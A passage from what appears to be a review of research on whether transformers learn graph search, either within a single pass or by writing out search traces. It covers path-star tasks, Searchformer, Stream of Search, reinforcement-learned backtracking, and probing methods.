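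Saparov and colleagues trained a six-layer transformer for each kind of graph, each on 883 million examples of up to 41 vertices. These transformers did not have the causal constraint, which lets each token in a text-generating transformer attend only to earlier tokens. Leaving it out helps when the edges come in random order.

The network trained on random graphs did badly at larger look-aheads, even at values such as five that occurred, though rarely, in its training data. Checking one or two steps ahead was nearly always enough during training, so training put little pressure on the network to learn more. The network trained on stars did reasonably well on balanced graphs and worse on random graphs. The network trained on balanced graphs was almost perfect on all three kinds.

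The architecture and the number of examples were the same each time, so the training graphs must account for the difference. A network with no built-in search procedure and no room to write out intermediate steps had learned to pick the right next step in almost any graph of this size. Inspection of its layers suggests that it works out which vertices can reach which others. For small graphs, this is the clearest evidence so far against Weston and colleagues' 2015 suggestion.

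The network did not generalize far beyond its training data. Another network, trained only on look-aheads up to 12, also handled 13 and 14 but nothing larger. The same architecture handled look-aheads up to 20 when its training data included them, so its depth did not cause this limit.

### Training graphs that are too hard

A network can also learn a shortcut when its random training graphs are too difficult for it. Ye, Fu and colleagues show this in *Transformers Provably Learn Algorithmic Solutions for Graph Connectivity*, where networks receive a complete table of the links in an undirected graph and must decide whether a route connects each pair of vertices. A two-layer transformer trained on random graphs of 20 vertices got almost every new random graph completely right. But it got almost none right when the graphs consisted of two separate chains of ten vertices, or of two separate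 groups of ten with every pair within a group linked.

The network had learned to count links. Two vertices with many links each usually belong to the same connected part of a random graph, so the count often predicts correctly whether a path joins them. In the two separate groups, every vertex has many links but no route connects the groups, so the count is misleading for a pair with one vertex in each.

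The network had enough layers for the chains. In the simplified transformer that Ye and colleagues analyse, each layer multiplies together three copies of the previous layer's output, so the distance it can cover triples with each layer. Two layers cover nine steps, the full length of a ten-vertex chain. The problem came from training graphs with longer routes. The network could not detect those connections by following links, but the link count often predicted them correctly, so training strengthened the shortcut. On graphs within the network's range, the shortcut mainly causes errors by connecting vertices in separate parts of the graph, so training suppresses it.

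This suggests that leaving out the graphs that are too hard would help. A standard two-layer transformer trained only on random graphs with distances of up to nine did generalize to the two chains. One-layer networks, whose range is three steps, did best when trained on graphs with distances of up to three. With a limit of two, they failed on longer chains, and with a limit of four, they struggled to learn the algorithm at all.

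### Larger graphs and larger networks

Saparov and colleagues next tested how transformers' success depends on scale. For each graph size, they trained 14 eight-layer networks, each with different random starting weights, on 236 million balanced examples. As the graphs grew, the share of networks that reached 99.5 per cent accuracy on the training task fell almost to zero. Ye and colleagues' theory cannot explain this drop by a lack of depth, because six layers had already been enough for graphs with 41 vertices.

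To test the effect of network size, they fixed the maximum graph size at 31 vertices and trained networks with widely varying numbers of parameters, four of each size. Larger networks reached a plateau in the error sooner, but size had no clear relation to how much training they needed to get off the plateau and learn the task. Transformers with the causal constraint and a more modern way of encoding position had the same difficulties, and so did networks that received the edges as English sentences.

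Saparov and colleagues conclude that larger models will probably not acquire robust search through standard training. The evidence for such a broad prediction is thin, because all these networks were small, the comparison of network sizes used a single graph size, and four runs per network size is too few when results depend so much on the random starting weights. The researchers acknowledge that search ability might emerge in much larger models, and that a curriculum or a different architecture might help.

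The training budget was also fixed, so a network still on the plateau after 236 million examples might leave it with more training. The six-layer network that mastered 41 vertices had trained on almost four times as many examples, but in batches four times as large, so it made about the same number of weight updates. Networks took longer to learn the algorithm as graphs grew, but the experiments don't show that there is a size at which they would never learn it.

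### Grids and chains

A network can also learn a graph during training instead of reading it from the prompt. In *Transformers Can Learn Connectivity in Some Graphs but Not Others*, Roy and Saparov (2025) trained four-layer transformers on one fixed graph at a time. Each model received only a pair of vertices and had to predict whether a directed path leads from the first to the second. The training data covered all pairs except a small test set.

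The experiments used two kinds of graph. In a grid, every vertex has coordinates and every edge increases one coordinate by one. A route from *u* to *v* exists exactly when no coordinate of *v* is smaller than the corresponding coordinate of *u*. A network that learns the coordinates can therefore tell whether a route exists by comparing two short lists of numbers, without following any edges. The other kind of graph consists of several separate chains, for which no such simple comparison works.

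With 100 vertices, the networks learned a two-dimensional grid almost perfectly, and wider networks did even better. On ten chains of ten vertices, accuracy was about 80 per cent, and larger networks did not improve it. That is a poor score, because always answering "no" would get at least two thirds of the test questions right.

The contrast between the two kinds of graph depends heavily on the length of the chains, though the paper's title makes it sound fixed. Accuracy came close to 100 per cent when Roy and Saparov kept ten chains and increased the total to 200 vertices or more, and also when they divided 100 vertices into only five chains. In both cases each chain had at least 20 vertices.

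They suggest that short chains provide too little training data, and the number of examples supports this. A ten-by-ten grid has 2,925 pairs connected by a route, while ten chains of ten have only 450. Ten chains of five, where accuracy was about 60 per cent, have just 100, and up to 40 of those went into the test set. The grid and the chains with 100 vertices therefore differ in both shape and number of positive examples.

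### The path-star task

Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024), in *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction*, devised a task that looks easier than any of these. A path-star graph has several arms of equal length leading away from the start. The prompt lists the edges in random order, then the start and a goal at the end of one arm, and the model has to write out the arm that leads to the goal. Frydenlund (2024), in *The Mystery of the Pathological Path-Star Task for Language Models*, gives a small example:

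```
4 → 9 → 1  → 3
4 → 8 → 2  → 7
4 → 5 → 10 → 6
```

The start is 4, the goal is 7, and the answer is "4, 8, 2, 7". The look-ahead is three, because a forward search has to follow the arms to their ends. Working backwards is much easier, because there are no alternatives to examine. Only one edge leads to 7, from 2, and only one leads to 2, from 8, which is next to the start. A model that works backwards only needs to follow this chain, but it has to do so within a single pass, before it writes the 8.

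Bachmann and Nagarajan trained two sizes of transformer and a recurrent model, Mamba, on 200,000 graphs for each combination of arm number and arm length. The test graphs had the same shape as the training graphs. All the models learned to pick an arm at random, so they were right about half the time with two arms and about a fifth of the time with five.

### How the training signal disappears

They attribute the failure to teacher forcing, the standard way of training language models. When the model learns to predict a token of the answer, its input contains all the correct earlier tokens, whatever the model itself would have written. In the example, the model faces three predictions, leaving aside the 4, which it can copy from the question:

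| Correct tokens in the input | Token to predict | What is enough to predict it |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 8 | tracing the arm back from 7 |
| 4, 8 | 2 | looking up the edge that leaves 8 |
| 4, 8, 2 | 7 | looking up the edge that leaves 2, or copying the goal |

With *p* for the prompt, training tries to maximize

log *P*(8 | *p*, 4) + log *P*(2 | *p*, 4, 8) + log *P*(7 | *p*, 4, 8, 2)

A transformer quickly learns to look up an edge. The second and third probabilities then approach 1 and their logarithms approach 0, so these terms have almost no further influence on the weights. The first probability is still ⅓, because the model is choosing at random among three arms, and log ⅓ is about −1.1. From then on, the model has to learn to trace the arm from this one term.

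Bachmann and Nagarajan call the lookup a "Clever Hans cheat", after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to cues from its trainer. To check for it, they gave trained models a randomly chosen first vertex. The models followed that arm to its end almost every time, whether or not it led to the goal. The exception was with 20 arms, where the models had trouble even fitting the training data.

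The model can't learn from the first term alone. Suppose that tracing an arm takes four operations in a row and the network has ten candidates for each. Only one of the 10,000 combinations gives the right vertex. A combination with three correct operations and one wrong one does no better than chance, so the error doesn't guide training towards the solution. Bachmann and Nagarajan concede that this argument has exceptions. For example, if the network tends to repeat the same operation at every step, there are only ten possibilities to try.

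### Reversed answers and hidden answers

They tested the explanation by changing the model's input and what it had to predict. The table gives the accuracy of GPT-2 Large, a 2019 language model that they trained further on the task. Arm lengths include the start.

| Training | 2 arms of 5 | 2 arms of 20 | 5 arms of 5 | 10 arms of 5 | 20 arms of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice of arm | 50 | 50 | 20 | 10 | 5 |
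| Standard | 48.9 | 49.2 | 19.4 | 10.3 | 3.5 |
| First vertex only | 50.2 | 50.4 | 18.9 | 10.4 | 4.5 |
| Answer reversed | 99.9 | 99.9 | 99.6 | 99.8 | 99.9 |
| Earlier answer tokens hidden | 99.9 | 0.0 | 99.0 | 97.8 | 0.0 |

The task becomes easy when the model writes the path backwards, from the goal to the start, because every step is then a simple lookup. This works only because the researchers knew which order would help. The model also no longer has to look ahead in any single pass, so its high scores are not evidence that it searches internally.

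In the last row, dummy symbols replace the correct earlier tokens during both training and testing. The model never receives part of the answer, so it cannot cheat and has to work out the whole path from the prompt. GPT-2 Large could do this unless the graph had many arms or long ones. During training it learned the vertices near the goal first, as one would expect if it was working backwards. The models trained from scratch could not learn the task this way, except for the small transformer on the simplest graph.

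The models trained to predict only the first vertex also failed, even though they could not use the lookup. Frydenlund found the same result in 11 runs for each of four graph sizes. The lookup therefore does not actively interfere with learning the first step. The first vertex alone is too weak a training signal in this setup.

Saparov and colleagues' networks did learn from that kind of signal, since the next vertex was their only target, so the missing signal from the rest of the path can't be the whole explanation. Their networks also differed in having no causal constraint, a practically endless supply of new graphs, and training problems with many different look-aheads, some of them easy.

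### Learning from shorter versions of the same problem

Frydenlund found that several details of the setup matter, including the causal constraint, which lets an edge receive information only from edges listed before it. Under this constraint, the network has to join the edge from 8 to 2 with the edge from 2 to 7 differently depending on which comes first. Transformers without the constraint did much better. The most successful, which also trained on several questions about each graph, learned the task in every run with two, three and five arms and in 10 of 11 runs with four. The standard text-generating transformer never learned the task with fully shuffled edges, although Frydenlund proved that some setting of its weights would solve it.

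A year later, Frydenlund (2025), in *Language Models, Graph Searching, and Supervision Adulteration*, showed that this kind of transformer can learn the task too. His eight-layer networks still failed under the original kind of training, even with only nine vertices. They succeeded on small graphs after any of several changes:

- hiding or replacing some of the correct tokens in the input
- training the network to rank all the coming vertices instead of predicting only the next one
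- training on certain trees and testing on path-stars
- mixing arms of different lengths
- letting the question name any vertex on the arm instead of always the last one

The last change shows most clearly why these changes help. In the example, the question can now be which arm contains 8, 2 or 7. For 8, the network only has to copy the 8 as its first step. For 2, it needs one backward lookup, and for 7, it needs two. Each question adds one operation to a procedure the network has already learned, so it never has to find the whole combination at once. Frydenlund argues that all the successful changes work by providing shorter versions of the problem. Several of them leave the cheat available, so preventing it isn't necessary. The proofs of Ran-Milo and colleagues also suggest that shorter versions help, since their models learned to follow long chains only if the training data included starting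 points near the end.

In one failed experiment, he had networks first list the arms in a fixed order, writing the first and last vertex of each. This doesn't require choosing an arm, only following each one to its end. Networks learned the task in only 4 of 80 runs. They found the first vertices but could not match them with the right ends. The hard part seems to be putting an arm together from shuffled edges in one pass, and choosing between arms seems to add little difficulty.

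None of the changes worked reliably as the graphs grew, and Frydenlund tried at most five arms and 15 vertices per arm. The results are also fragile. Another group had already tried questions that name any vertex on the arm and found that they did not help. Frydenlund repeated the experiment under conditions close to the original ones, with a fixed training set and the question after the graph, and only 3 of 20 runs succeeded. A researcher who ran it once or twice could easily have concluded that such questions never help.

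### New training objectives

Path-star has since become a common test for alternatives to next-token prediction. *Predicting the Order of Upcoming Tokens Improves Language Modeling* (2025) trains a model to predict the order in which upcoming tokens appear, an idea close to Frydenlund's ranking. On graphs with five arms of length five, this was the only objective tested that gave perfect accuracy. Multi-token prediction, in which a model predicts several future tokens at once, failed on the same graphs. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) trains a model to predict its own next internal state as well as the next token. This model solved close to 100 per cent of the problems for every path-star shape tested, while multi-token prediction did not.

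Multi-token prediction helps on some graphs. *How Transformers Learn to Plan via Multi-Token Prediction* (2026) studies why, using a simplified two-layer transformer and a star graph with two paths of three vertices. It links the benefit to the task being easier when working backward from the goal.

Diffusion language models use the same fact differently. They start with a fully masked answer and fill it in over several passes, not necessarily from left to right. *Discrete Diffusion Models Exploit Asymmetry to Solve Lookahead Planning Tasks* (2026) points out that an ordinary language model has to trace the arm all the way back before it can write its first token, while a diffusion model can start with the vertex next to the goal and work from there. In *On the Trainability of Masked Diffusion Language Models via Blockwise Locality* (2026), several such models came close to perfect accuracy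 with five arms of length five, while a standard model's accuracy stayed at one in five. Only filling in the path from the goal backwards gave a reliable training signal.

The success of models that use several passes is little evidence of whether a model can search within one pass, because each pass can do a single lookup and leave the rest to later passes. But these models have an advantage over a model trained on reversed answers, since nobody has to specify which order to use.

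Frydenlund considers path-star unsuitable for comparing planning methods. Models can learn to solve small instances with ordinary next-token training once the data include easier versions of the task, so a new objective that succeeds where the original setup failed may only be making up for an unusually unhelpful training set rather than improving planning.

### When the network memorizes the graph

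Nagarajan, who helped devise path-star, later co-authored *Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why* (Noroozizadeh, Nagarajan and colleagues, 2025), in which next-token training succeeds on a version of the task. All the examples used the same enormous path-star graph, so the network could store it in its weights. The network learned every edge separately, in both directions, and practised finding the path to some of the arm ends. In the test, it had to find the paths to other ends. It had trained on every edge of these paths, but never on any of them as a whole.

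The networks did well on graphs with up to 50,000 vertices and paths of six to ten steps, even when the path-finding examples, drawn from 75 per cent of the arms, contained only the first vertex. The same training signal was too weak when every prompt contained a new graph.

Noroozizadeh and colleagues found that the network represents each vertex as a vector, and that the vectors for the first and last vertices of an arm end up closer to each other than to those of other arms. This happened even when the network trained only on individual edges. The network can then pick whichever first vertex is closest to the goal, which takes a single comparison. If it had stored the edges as a lookup table, it would still have had to chain up to ten lookups, and the argument about 10,000 combinations would apply with even more force. When the researchers froze the vectors at their starting values, the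 network could not learn the task.

On Roy and Saparov's grids, a network can likewise compare coordinates instead of following edges. In both cases, training on a fixed graph lets the network solve a problem with many steps by comparing positions. This is useful if the graph represents lasting facts about the world, but it cannot help with a new graph in a prompt, because the network has had no chance to learn the positions of that graph's vertices.

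### From small graphs to language models

The most informative experiments here change only the network's training. A six-layer transformer learned to search when trained on balanced graphs but not when trained on random ones, and removing the hardest graphs from training led a model to learn an algorithm instead of a link-counting rule. These comparisons show that it is unsafe to infer what a task requires from a network's failure after training on one dataset, as the 2015 claim did.

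To design the balanced graphs, Saparov and colleagues had to work out which shortcuts a network might find and block each one. The finished network contains no hand-written search procedure, but it owes its ability to training data that the researchers designed around the problem of search. The text that language models learn from is not prepared with such care.

Ordinary text may be more helpful in other ways. It contains short and long arguments side by side, and its words have meanings, whereas the vertices in these graphs are arbitrary numbers. Frydenlund therefore expects complex tasks to suffer much less from the path-star problem, if at all. Bachmann and Nagarajan conjecture the opposite for tasks such as writing a story whose ending depends on a backstory planned in advance. Neither prediction was tested on natural text. GPT-2 Large was pretrained on ordinary text, yet it still chose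 arms at random under standard training. With the earlier tokens hidden, it learned graphs that models trained from scratch could not, but it was also much larger. Bachmann and Nagarajan did not test larger language models, and they note that a model that had already learned to find paths step by step might solve the task.

Frydenlund also warns against treating graph search as a substitute for search in general. Someone looking at a chessboard or a printed maze can see which moves are possible and only has to work out where they lead. A transformer that reads a shuffled list of edges has to reconstruct the graph before it can search it, and his experiment with the ends of the arms suggests that small networks fail at this step.

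## Training models to write out their search

The proofs show that small transformers can represent written search and, under simplified conditions, learn it. In practice, researchers have mostly run a search program on many problems, turned each run into text, and trained a model to predict that text.

### A search run as text

Take the map from earlier, with the office as the start and the bathroom as the goal:

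```
           kitchen    bathroom
              |          |
hallway --- office --- garden --- bedroom
```

A program carries out a depth-first search and records what it does:

```
problem   hallway-office, kitchen-office, office-garden,
          garden-bathroom, garden-bedroom
          from office to bathroom
search    office
          hallway, dead end, back to office
          kitchen, dead end, back to office
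          garden
          bathroom, goal
plan      office, garden, bathroom
```

The whole record is one training example, so the model is trained to write the two wrong turns as well as the right one. During testing, it receives only the problem and writes the rest. Most experiments compare this model with a solution-only model, whose training examples leave out the search lines.

The designer decides how much of the search to write down. For example, this record leaves out why the search tried the hallway first. If the program had a basis for that choice, the model would have to work it out in its activations, so written search usually relies on some internal computation too.

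### Searchformer

Lehnert, Sukhbaatar and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond A**, trained transformers on runs of A*, a search algorithm that examines the most promising place first. For each place *n* it adds the number of steps from the start, *c*(*n*), to an estimate of the steps remaining, *h*(*n*), and picks the place with the lowest total. In a maze, the estimate is the distance to the goal if there were no walls. On the map of rooms, a run in their format looks like this, with *c* and *h* after each name:

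```
create office    0 2
close  office    0 2
create hallway   1 3
create kitchen   1 1
create garden    1 1
close  kitchen   1 1
close  garden    1 1
create bathroom  2 0
create bedroom   2 2
close  bathroom  2 0
plan   office garden bathroom
```

"Create" adds a room to the list of places to examine, and "close" marks it as examined. The kitchen and the garden both have a total of 2, and here A* happens to waste a step examining the kitchen. It never examines the hallway, whose total is 4.

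Models trained on such traces reproduced both the trace and the plan without any wrong tokens for over 90 per cent of new mazes, even though the traces were thousands of tokens long. Models trained only on solutions did much worse with 100,000 or fewer training mazes, and their accuracy dropped faster as the mazes grew.

The second task was Sokoban, a puzzle in which a worker pushes boxes onto marked squares and one wrong push can make the puzzle unsolvable. Here Lehnert and colleagues added another stage of training. For each training puzzle, the model wrote 32 traces. If the shortest one that led to an optimal plan was shorter than the original trace, it replaced the original in the training data. The model then trained on the new data, and the researchers repeated the process twice more. They called the result Searchformer. These are the percentages for 200 new puzzles:

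| Training | Parameters | Solved | Solved optimally |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solutions only | 45 million | 90.3 | 86.8 |
| A* traces | 45 million | 92.5 | 90.8 |
| Searchformer, three rounds | 45 million | 95.5 | 93.7 |
| Solutions only | 175 million | 95.7 | 90.0 |
| A* traces | 175 million | 95.2 | 93.2 |
| Solutions only | 757 million | 96.5 | 92.2 |

When it found an optimal plan, the final Searchformer used 26.8 per cent fewer search steps on average than A*. A* had broken ties at random in the training traces, so the shortest of the model's 32 attempts would often be one with lucky tie-breaks. Training on those attempts probably taught the model which of several equally rated states to try first, in which case it was doing part of the search in its activations instead of writing it out.

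The Sokoban scores are weaker evidence than the maze results that training on traces helps. A three-point difference is only six puzzles, and at 175 million parameters the solution-only model solved as many puzzles as the one trained on traces. Traces mainly helped models find optimal plans and learn from less data. They also take a lot of compute, because their length can grow exponentially with the length of the plan.

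### Stream of Search

In *Stream of Search (SoS)*, Gandhi, Lee and colleagues (2024) used the number game Countdown to test whether a model could learn from several imperfect search strategies at once. The player combines given numbers by addition, subtraction, multiplication and division to reach a target. With four numbers, there are 6 × 3 × 1 ways to choose the successive pairs and 4 × 4 × 4 ways to choose the operations, for a total of 1,152 possible paths.

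"Stream of Search" ran twelve search strategies, two depth-first and ten breadth-first, on 500,000 arithmetic problems. To keep the runs short, the strategies discarded options that looked unpromising, so only 57 per cent of the runs reached the target. In one example, the task is to make 18 from 74, 24, 36 and 44. The run lists 30 partial results before it finds 74 − 44 = 30, 36 − 24 = 12 and 30 − 12 = 18. The text of the run includes the current numbers, the moves between branches and the check against the target, but not the scores used to choose which options to discard.

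A transformer with 250 million parameters, trained from scratch on these search runs, solved 51.3 per cent of new problems. The same network trained instead on a correct solution to every problem solved 25.7 per cent. The search model made about two arithmetic errors per run, and the states it visited did not closely match those of any single strategy.

Gandhi, Lee and colleagues then had the model write new runs, kept those that reached the target, and trained the model on them. Three rounds of this raised its accuracy by about five percentage points. Another method, which used reinforcement learning to reward runs for reaching the target and for being short, raised it by about six.

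The improved models solved about 36 per cent of the training problems on which the original run had failed. This figure overstates how far they surpassed the strategies they learned from, because another of the twelve strategies could often have solved the same problem. The models solved about 4 per cent of the problems that all twelve strategies failed to solve. A program that tried all 1,152 paths would solve every one of those problems, so they were hard only for strategies that discard options.

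### When copying a search holds a model back

A year later, Qin, Alvarez-Melis and colleagues (2025), in *To Backtrack or Not to Backtrack*, repeated the comparison on Countdown but let the solution-only model try many times. They trained two small transformers with 17 million parameters each, one on depth-first traces and one on solutions alone. With the same amount of computation at test time, the trace model wrote one long search while the solution-only model wrote many short answers. The solution-only model solved more problems when a problem counted as solved if any of those answers was correct.

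The two Countdown results are compatible, because the solution-only model in Stream of Search had only one attempt per problem. A program that samples many answers from a network and keeps a correct one is running a crude built-in search. Qin and colleagues therefore compared written search with a simple built-in search, which did better on Countdown, a game with short solutions and easily checked answers.

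The model trained on search traces did better on hard Sudoku puzzles. Solving one requires filling in about 60 cells, and one wrong guess makes the attempt fail, so starting over is wasteful. Qin and colleagues likewise found that backtracking helps more when the search tree is deep.

The quality of the traces also mattered. The Countdown search program solved 57 per cent of its problems, and the model trained on its runs tended to make many mistakes on the same problems. Increasing the model from 3 million to 144 million parameters did not help, because the model was already close to the limit set by its training data. The Sudoku program solved about 98 per cent of its puzzles, and larger models did perform better on that task.

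Shorter traces could also help. When Qin and colleagues left one intermediate step out of each Countdown trace, the model did about as well as the one trained only on solutions. It could evidently handle that step internally, and writing out every step had used computation without improving the search.

### Fewer layers, but still hard on larger graphs

Saparov and colleagues tested networks that write out their steps on the kind of graphs that had caused trouble for their single-pass networks. In the depth-first version, the network received a graph and the vertices visited so far, and had to name the next vertex. In the selection-inference version, the network first selected a visited vertex that still had an unvisited child, and then named one of that vertex's unvisited children. Repeating these two steps eventually reaches the goal.

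Three layers were enough for depth-first search at every graph size tested, and the selection-inference networks had four. The number of layers could stay fixed, as the proofs would suggest, but training became harder in both versions as the graphs grew. Larger networks did not fix this. On depth-first search in graphs of up to 35 vertices, they learned from fewer examples but needed more total computation.

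Saparov and colleagues conclude that transformers still struggle on larger graphs even when they write out their steps. On depth-first search, the transformers eventually learned the task at every size tested, so the problem was the amount of training needed.

Their format may have made the task harder than necessary. The list contained each visited vertex once and left out returns to earlier vertices, so after a dead end the network had to find, in a single pass, the most recent vertex with an unvisited child, which could be far back in the list. In Ma and Sojoudi's traces, the model instead writes every return as a separate step. Random training graphs also rarely required the network to go back far. Inserting blank tokens at random between the visited vertices taught a seven-layer network to go back further, but did not make larger graphs easier to learn.

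### Deciding when to turn back

Phua, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026), in *Can Transformers Learn to Verify During Backtracking Search?*, identified two reasons why learning from traces can fail. First, the information needed for a decision may be spread across the trace. To know that it has finished with a vertex, the model has to recall every child it has visited. If it recalls each one with probability *r*, it recalls all *k* children with probability *r*ᵏ. At 99 per cent per child, it would succeed 96 per cent of the time with four children but only 28 per cent with 128. Accuracy in their experiments fell roughly this way. Listing the visited children again at each step fixed the problem.

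The second reason is that the model may learn to rely on how the search reached its current state. The decision to turn back should depend only on that state, meaning the choices now in force and the alternatives already tried. Two runs that reach the same state by different routes should continue in the same way. But next-token training rewards any pattern that helps predict the next token, and the earlier steps of a solver's run often contain clues to what the solver did next.

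The main test was 3-SAT, where the task is to set variables to true or false so that every condition in a list is true. Suppose two of the conditions are "not *a*, or not *b*" and "not *a*, or *b*, or not *c*". If the model sets *a* to true, a conventional program works out that *b* must be false. If the model then sets *c* to true, the second condition fails and the program reports a conflict. The model must then write "backtrack", after which the program restores the earlier state and the search continues with *c* set to false.

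The transformers had six layers and about 6 million parameters, and were trained on 5,000 solver runs with 50 variables and about 200 conditions. Phua and colleagues collected 28,420 pairs of situations with the same state but different histories. A standard transformer chose the same action in both situations for only 71 per cent of the pairs.

Their remedy lets the model attend only to the problem and the current state at each decision, not to earlier decisions. With this restriction, the two choices agreed in every pair. The table gives the percentage of new problems solved, first with the full record of the search in the input and then with only the problem and the current state.

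| Network and training data | Full record | Current state only |
|---|---|---|
| Standard attention, whole runs | 16.5 | 4.8 |
| Restricted attention, whole runs | 28.9 | 93.4 |
| Standard attention, 100,000 single states | – | 93.0 |
| Small non-transformer network, single states | – | 99.2 |

The third row shows that a standard transformer can learn the rule when its training examples contain no history. Hiding random parts of the history during training did not work, nor did keeping only the last three decisions. Even the restricted model did badly when given the full history. Phua and colleagues attribute this to the length of the input, which put the current state at later positions than any in the model's training data.

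In the runs that scored 93.4 per cent, a program made the deductions, detected the conflicts, kept track of the state and carried out the backtracking, so the figure does not measure written search. Without that program, every model solved almost nothing. The model only had to decide to backtrack after the program had exposed a conflict, and attempts to teach it to recognize earlier that a branch would fail did not help. The column with 16.5 and 28.9 per cent is the closer comparison, because a model that searches in its own text can see its full record.

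### Searching a tree that is not in the prompt

Most of these experiments specify the whole problem at the start. In *Transformers in the Dark* (Kim, Zeng and colleagues, 2026), the model instead discovers a tree as it searches. At each step, the model names one unvisited vertex. The environment returns the vertex's children and a noisy estimate of the vertex's value, based on the rewards that random walks from there would reach. In the main experiment, the trees had 127 vertices and eight rewarded leaves, and the model could take 50 steps.

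The model only chooses where to go next. Kim and colleagues prove that a three-layer transformer can carry out two simple strategies: picking an unvisited vertex at random, or picking one whose parent has the highest estimate. Twelve layers are enough for strategies that walk down from the root at every step. One of these is UCT, a method from game-playing programs that balances promising branches against less-explored ones. The proofs assume idealized attention and require the vectors to grow with the number of steps allowed.

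They then trained eight-layer transformers on 14,000 runs of these strategies. On new trees and small mazes, each transformer found rewards about as well as the strategy it had copied. For the simple strategies, the transformer's probabilities for the next vertex were also close to the original's, but for strategies that walk down from the root they were often quite different. The training text recorded only the chosen vertex and left out the walk, so the transformer had to work out the whole walk in one pass. Similar success at finding rewards is therefore poor evidence that a model has learned the algorithm in its training data.

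The last experiment used Qwen3-8B, a language model with 8 billion parameters. Without special training, it did no better on the trees than choosing at random. Kim and colleagues trained it further on search runs in a different task, getting from one academic paper to another through a network of related papers. The table shows how often the model reached the target.

| | Model chooses the next paper | UCT chooses the next paper |
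|---|---|---|
| Before training | 26.2 | 28.6 |
| After training | 50.0 | 54.8 |

Kim and colleagues take this as evidence that training improved the model's ability to search. But accuracy rose just as much when UCT made the choices, and that gain can't come from the model choosing better. The model also estimated how close each paper was to the target, and better estimates could explain most of the gain in both cases. The percentages fit a test set of 42 problems, which would mean that built-in search led by only two problems after training.

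### Does imitating a search count?

When Searchformer or the Stream of Search model answers a question, the surrounding code only feeds each generated token back into the model. The tokens determine which branches are explored, when the search returns to an earlier state and when it stops. By the definition used here, this is search without a built-in search procedure, and it contradicts the 2015 claim for problems of this size. The 3-SAT system does not qualify because a program carried out much of its search.

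A person wrote the search algorithm that these models use, and the models learned it from training data instead of having it built into the inference code. It would therefore be misleading to say that they discovered how to search by themselves. On Countdown, the model copied the weaknesses of a mediocre depth-first search along with its method, so the designer's choice of algorithm still affected the result. The differentiable neural computer had similar help when an optimal planner supplied its training targets. The single-pass networks of Saparov and colleagues had less help, because their training data contained correct next steps but no search runs.

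Imitation also has the practical drawback that producing the traces requires a program that can already solve many of the problems. Gandhi, Lee and colleagues point out that such a program is not always available. When it is, running it directly usually takes less compute and is more reliable than using a model trained on its traces. Traces are therefore most useful if a model can improve on them or use what it has learned where no solver exists. Results on Countdown offer some evidence of improvement, but none of these experiments tested whether a model trained on one game's traces searches better in another domain.

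### Backtracking from final-answer rewards

Reinforcement learning on final answers can work without demonstrations. *How Much Backtracking is Enough?* (2025) describes two views of this training. Some researchers think models such as DeepSeek-R1 were learning to search, because they began to write words like "wait" and to reconsider their work. Others argue that the training only amplifies abilities the models already had from pretraining.

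Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners*, provide the best evidence that reinforcement learning amplifies search behaviours a model already has. They trained two language models of about 3 billion parameters, Qwen-2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B, on Countdown with identical reinforcement learning. Both started with low scores, but Qwen reached about 60 per cent and Llama only 30. Before this training, Qwen checked its work and backtracked fairly often, while Llama rarely did either.

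To test whether this difference was the cause, the researchers first trained Llama on a small set of worked examples that included backtracking. After the same reinforcement learning, Llama matched Qwen. Examples with wrong final answers worked just as well, so Llama was not simply learning solutions. Llama stayed at 30 to 35 per cent when the examples were the same length but filled with meaningless tokens, so longer answers do not explain the improvement.

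They also trained Llama on 8.3 million tokens of mathematical text selected for backtracking, checking and similar habits. Llama then improved about as much as Qwen, but a version trained on text without these habits did not. Another model had rewritten both sets of text in the same format, so the format can't explain the difference.

Qin and colleagues obtained one result supporting each side. After reinforcement learning, their solution-only Countdown model solved just over 40 per cent of the test problems at the first attempt. Before the training, it had already solved almost all of these at least once in 64 attempts. Its answers also became less varied, and extra attempts helped less than before. This looks like amplification, since the training made the model more likely to give answers it could already produce.

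Reinforcement learning changed the model trained on depth-first traces differently. The model had been copying a program that solved 57 per cent of problems. After reinforcement learning, it solved nearly 70 per cent, and its mistakes resembled the program's less. This training used no new problems, so the model had improved its search strategy. It could already backtrack, however, so the experiment does not show how models acquire that ability.

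In *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026) could examine the question more directly because they controlled everything the model had learned. They pretrained a transformer on chains of simple rules for rewriting symbols, then rewarded only correct final answers. After this second stage, the model solved problems that the pretrained model rarely solved even with far more attempts. It first became more reliable at the individual rules, then combined several of them into single steps that it reused. Training only on the model's own correct answers helped early on but then stalled.

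This is good evidence that reinforcement learning can build procedures the model did not have before, but they appeared only if pretraining had already taught it to organize the simple rules into longer reductions. The new procedures were shortcuts through a calculation and did not involve returning from a failed branch. The simplified tree-searching agent of Yang and colleagues is still the clearest case of backtracking learned from rewards alone.

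The two views can be reconciled. Reinforcement learning can strengthen a behaviour only if the model sometimes produces it and it sometimes leads to a reward. Training can then combine and refine the behaviour into something the original model almost never did. Llama backtracked so rarely that 250 training steps did not make it do so regularly. Longer training might have worked, as might easier problems, which the models of Ran-Milo and colleagues needed, but Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues tested neither. A small amount of suitable text was enough to get Llama to start backtracking. People write such text without thinking of a search algorithm, although it was uncommon even in the mathematical collections the researchers examined.

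## Looking inside trained networks for search

Researchers have to examine a network's activations to tell an internal search from a shortcut, because an internal search doesn't leave its dead ends in the text as a written search does.

### What the methods can prove

Suppose a transformer receives a map in which the office connects to the kitchen and the garden, and the garden connects to the bathroom. When asked for the first step from the office to the bathroom, it answers "garden".

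A probe is a small classifier, usually a linear one, that researchers train to predict some fact from a network's activations. For example, it might use the activations at the token "garden" to predict whether the bathroom lies beyond the garden. If it succeeds on new maps, the activations contain the fact in an easily readable form, but the network may not use it. The probe may also have learned to compute the fact itself, so careful studies train the same probe on an untrained network or on the raw input for comparison.

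Activation patching tests whether a particular activation affects the network's answer. The researchers run the network on a second map, with the bathroom beyond the kitchen, and save its activations. Then they run the first map again and replace one activation with its counterpart from the second run. If the answer shifts from "garden" towards "kitchen", it depends on something in that activation, though the test does not identify what. If the answer does not shift, the activation may still matter, because the network may hold the same information in several places. Ablation is a cruder test that sets the activation to zero.

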